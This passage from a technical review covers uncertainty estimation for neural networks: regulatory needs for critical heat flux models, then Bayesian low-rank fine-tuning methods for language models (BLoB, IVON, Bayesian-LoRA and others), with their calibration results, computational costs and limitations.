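Cazzola and colleagues argue that training for coverage is better than correcting intervals afterwards because it makes the network learn the different physical regimes. Their results support only the more limited claim that the Bayesian intervals were narrower than the adaptive conformal ones. The small difference in coverage probably explains only part of this. But no method trained for coverage predicted more accurately than the original network. Adaptive conformal prediction also widened the intervals in the transition without changing that network, so wider intervals there don't prove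 that a network has learned more physics.

An engineer can also apply conformal prediction to a network trained to output a noise level. Doing this separately for each regime would address the gap in the example if each regime had enough measurements.

### What a regulator would still need

NRC practice already accounts for errors that vary across a model's range. According to Kaizer and colleagues, if groups of measurements differ in their errors, the group with the worst results should determine the limit. Reviewers also look for regions where a model overestimates the critical heat flux. Plotting the errors against one input at a time can miss a region defined by a combination of inputs, such as low flow at high pressure. Recent reviews have therefore examined up to three inputs together, and found several such regions that needed further analysis or testing. Neither Furlong and colleagues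 nor Cazzola and colleagues report such a search.

A regulator would also want evidence from reactor-like fuel. Both studies used single, uniformly heated tubes, but a reactor contains unevenly heated bundles of rods with spacers between them. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports an international comparison of 48 models trained on the tube data. The models generally did well on unseen measurements within the range of the training data, but much worse on wider tubes and faster flows. Their predictions also varied widely where there were gaps in the training data within that range. The organisers left uncertainty estimates and rod bundles for the next phase.

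Random test sets, like those in both studies, contain few points in these gaps. NRC staff normally expect software to report an error or stop when someone uses a model outside its approved range, whatever interval the model gives.

Finally, the model's error is only one part of the margin. For accidents in which a reactor loses coolant, NRC guidance allows realistic "best-estimate" calculations, but they must include enough uncertainty to give a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a review of a method from the reactor company NuScale, similarly explains that an accurate model of critical heat flux isn't sufficient. Other uncertainties also affect the prediction, including those in the reactor's power, coolant flow, temperature and pressure. A network's interval for a tube with known conditions doesn't account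 for these uncertainties.

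## Fine-tuned language models

The networks that predicted deaths and critical heat flux were small enough for every weight to have its own distribution. Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, has about 7 billion weights. At two bytes each they take up 14 gigabytes, and a standard deviation for every weight would double that. Training needs far more memory, because Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps a gradient and two running averages for each parameter. Training both a mean and a standard deviation therefore takes 112 gigabytes, since it stores eight numbers per weight instead of four. Each draw of the weights also needs 7 billion random numbers and a complete run of the model.

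Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a large model for a task without retraining all of it. It keeps the original weight matrix $W_0$ of a layer fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536 numbers. This pair is called an adapter, and giving it a distribution takes little extra memory. Prediction still takes a lot of computation, because the whole model has to run again for each draw of the adapter.

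### BLoB

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies Bayes by Backprop to the adapter. It places a mean-field Gaussian over the entries of the matrix $A$ and trains a single value for each entry of $B$. $B$ starts at zero so that fine-tuning begins with exactly the original model, and noise in $B$ would change that starting point. When both matrices had the same initial noise, training failed on every data set.

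The prior for each entry of $A$ is normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. This centres the prior for $W$ on the original weights. The width of the prior for $W$ also depends on $B$, which training fits to the same data, so that prior isn't strictly fixed in advance.

The entries of $A$ are independent in the variational posterior, but the weights in each column of $W$ are correlated because they are different combinations of the same eight random numbers. A mean-field Gaussian over $W$ itself could not represent these correlations. However, a column of 4,096 weights can vary in only eight directions, and the model has no uncertainty in the others.

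Wang and colleagues make two further changes to suit short training runs. They compute each standard deviation as the square of a trained number instead of with the 2015 formula. In a test with only the complexity cost, the standard deviation settled in about 5,000 steps, compared with nearly 100,000 under the 2015 formula. They also reverse the schedule that Blundell and colleagues preferred, so the share of the complexity cost doubles with each minibatch and the model fits the data first. Training uses one draw per step, with Flipout, and prediction averages the probabilities from ten draws.

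They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on six sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions about common sense, elementary science and short passages. To test distribution shift, they gave college physics questions to the model fine-tuned on one of the elementary science sets. The first three columns show averages over the six fine-tuning sets, with accuracy and calibration error in percent.

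| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss | Physics accuracy | Physics calibration error | Physics log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7 | 18.1 | 1.53 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 1.66 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.3 | 17.3 | 1.43 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 1.67 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 77.3 | 19.3 | 1.48 | 30.6 | 17.5 | 1.39 |
| Unmodified Bayes by Backprop on $A$ | 75.6 | 15.2 | 1.06 | 30.2 | 26.1 | 1.62 |
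| BLoB, mean weights only | 78.7 | 12.1 | 0.69 | 31.9 | 22.9 | 1.53 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 77.6 | 5.1 | 0.53 | 31.6 | 18.3 | 1.46 |

On familiar questions, BLoB cut calibration error by more than two thirds without losing accuracy. Much of the improvement was present when prediction used only the mean weights, so training with noise helped even without noise at prediction. On physics, BLoB did better than ordinary fine-tuning but no better than the ensemble. Its log loss of 1.46 was worse than the 1.39 a model would get by giving each of the four answers a probability of 25%.

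Long training made ordinary fine-tuning look especially bad on the smallest set, which has 640 training questions. Every method trained for 5,000 steps of four questions, or about 31 passes through this set. Ordinary fine-tuning ended with a log loss of 3.17 there, compared with 0.63 for BLoB and 0.69 for giving both answers equal probability. With only five passes and a higher learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning had a log loss of 0.82 and BLoB 0.65. BLoB still did better on average across the six sets after this change, with a log loss of 0.54 against 0.98.

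Training with BLoB took 10% to 18% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. Answering the smallest set's test questions took 193 seconds instead of 17 because of the ten draws.

### IVON

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, took a different route and got the standard deviations from the optimiser. Adam already keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight, which it uses to set the size of that weight's steps. Their optimiser, IVON, replaces this with a running estimate of curvature, $h$, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value. Each step works as follows:

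1. Draw weights $\theta$ from the current normal distribution, with means $m$ and standard deviations $\sigma$.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat g$ at $\theta$ by ordinary backpropagation.
3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$.
4. Update the running averages $\bar g$ and $h$.
5. Move the mean and recompute the standard deviation:

$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{\bar g + \delta m}{h + \delta}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h+\delta)}}$$

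Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\delta$ acts as the prior and $\lambda$ is usually the number of training examples. Step 3 works because, on a curve with curvature $h$, the gradient changes by $h(\theta - m)$ between $m$ and $\theta$. Multiplying by $(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$ and averaging over draws gives $h$. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.1 for a weight with $h + \delta = 0.01$ and 0.01 for a weight with $h + \delta = 1$.

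A single estimate of $h$ is very noisy, as is the gradient for $\sigma$ in the 2015 algorithm. IVON reduces this noise by averaging over many steps, about 20,000 at a setting that Shen and colleagues recommend. It needs no separate trained parameter for $\sigma$, so it uses about as much memory and time as Adam. It still uses a mean-field Gaussian family.

Shen and colleagues used IVON to train GPT-2 language models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so lower is better. Compared with AdamW, a common version of Adam, IVON reduced perplexity from 18.1 to 17.9 for a model with 125 million weights, from 14.5 to 14.1 for 355 million and from 13.0 to 12.6 for 773 million. The improvement for the largest model is about 0.03 in log loss. Averaging over draws improved perplexity further only with more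 than eight draws. IVON was also more accurate and better calibrated than AdamW on image recognition.

An earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a computationally intensive reference posterior. The winning entry combined several separately trained IVON models, so the result doesn't show that a single model's predictions are close to the reference.

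### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) used IVON to train adapters in which both $A$ and $B$ are random. After training, they set the 10% of entries with the largest variance to zero. The table shows averages over the same six kinds of question for Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model with 3 billion weights. The Laplace method starts from the adapter that AdamW trained.

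| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON, ten draws | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

IVON gave the most accurate answers and added less than 1% to the time of a training step. BLoB's probabilities were more reliable, so it is the better choice when the probability matters more than the answer.

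Cong and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B to solve school maths problems, taking the most common answer from 32 generated solutions to each problem. The model got 66.9% right when trained with AdamW. With IVON, it got 68.3% using only the mean weights and 68.7% using four draws of the weights with eight solutions each, so most of the gain over AdamW came from better mean weights.

Other work has reduced the number of random quantities. ScalaBL (2025) draws one number per rank, so a layer with rank 8 and width 4,096 has eight variances instead of the 32,768 that BLoB needs. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off whole ranks. *BaRA* (2026) lets the rank itself vary with the input.

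*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates each adapter matrix from a much smaller random matrix, whose distribution need not be normal. On Llama-2-7B, its averages across the six question sets were about the same as BLoB's, with a calibration error of 5.0% and a log loss of 0.56, but it used four draws instead of ten. It was also trained with label smoothing, which by itself discourages overconfidence by setting the target for the correct answer at slightly over 90% instead of 100%. The paper's BLoB figures are identical to those published in 2024, so BLoB was probably trained without label smoothing.

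The method did better on larger models solving competition-style maths problems:

| Model | Method | Log loss of the written solution | Calibration error | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.17 | 12.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BLoB | 1.21 | 8.4 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bayesian-LoRA | 0.51 | 5.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.10 | 9.0 | 61.8 |
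| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BLoB | 0.99 | 7.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Bayesian-LoRA | 0.72 | 6.3 | 61.9 |

The second model has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. BLoB improved the probabilities on both models but made the answers slightly worse.

The strongest grounds for scepticism come from a benchmark with newer models. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual question sets leave these models little to learn. On one set, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. A Bayesian adapter then mostly recalibrates the model's existing predictions, which temperature scaling can do with a single number and a single run. On elementary science questions with Qwen3-1.7B, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 10.5% to 4.2% and BLoB reduced it to 4.6%, with equal log losses. On harder science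 questions with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, BLoB had a lower log loss than temperature scaling (0.90 against 1.06).

Samplawski and colleagues then varied the amount of training data for Qwen3-8B from 160 to 10,234 questions. The Bayesian methods gave better probabilities with little data, but all the methods gave similar results with more. In active learning on plots of mathematical functions, most of the Bayesian methods also reached a lower log loss than ordinary fine-tuning, although BLoB did about as well as Monte Carlo dropout.

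### The price of each draw

None of these methods eliminates the extra computation that repeated runs require, and Shen and colleagues think this will be difficult to fix. Samplawski and colleagues ran the draws one after another, which kept memory use close to that of an ordinary adapter but made every sampling method much slower. With four draws, Lin and colleagues found that prediction took 6.3 times as long as usual with BLoB and 2.8 times as long with their own method.

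Users therefore take too few draws for a 95% interval. The range from the lowest to the highest of ten draws contains, on average, only 82% of the variational posterior. The studies mainly average the draws to improve the predicted probability, which they score by accuracy, calibration error and log loss. They don't measure the coverage of credible intervals.

### What the spread leaves out

The draws all share the original weights $W_0$, so their spread describes only uncertainty about the fine-tuning. Suppose the fixed weights contribute 3 to the log-odds of an answer and the adapter adds an uncertain amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% interval for the answer's probability is then 92% to 97%. If the fixed weights' contribution were also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2, the interval would be 28% to 99.9%. A false answer learned in the original training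 can therefore get a high probability in every draw.

The probabilities for a multiple-choice question are about which option is correct, but in a long answer the model assigns probabilities to successive tokens. A low probability may mean only that the same fact could be worded differently, and a fluent false statement can have a high probability. In the maths results for Qwen2.5-14B, for example, log loss on the written solutions fell by three quarters, but the share of correct final answers rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tested BLoB only on classification and say that its use for generating text needs further study.

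None of these studies evaluated a high-stakes use. The closest test was by Samplawski and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images, to answer yes-or-no questions about radiology images, such as whether a picture contains the liver. They added increasing noise to 358 test cases, and accuracy fell sharply for every method. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's confidence in its wrong answers stayed high, while with BLoB and most other Bayesian methods its confidence dropped substantially. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

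Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on elementary science and tested it on exam questions about law and health. In law, their method reduced the calibration error from 35.2% to 16.5%, but only 37.9% of the answers were correct, and the log loss of 1.42 was still worse than that from giving four options equal probability. They argue that better calibration improves decisions in areas such as medical question answering, because a system can pass doubtful cases to a larger model or decline to answer, but their experiments did not measure those decisions.
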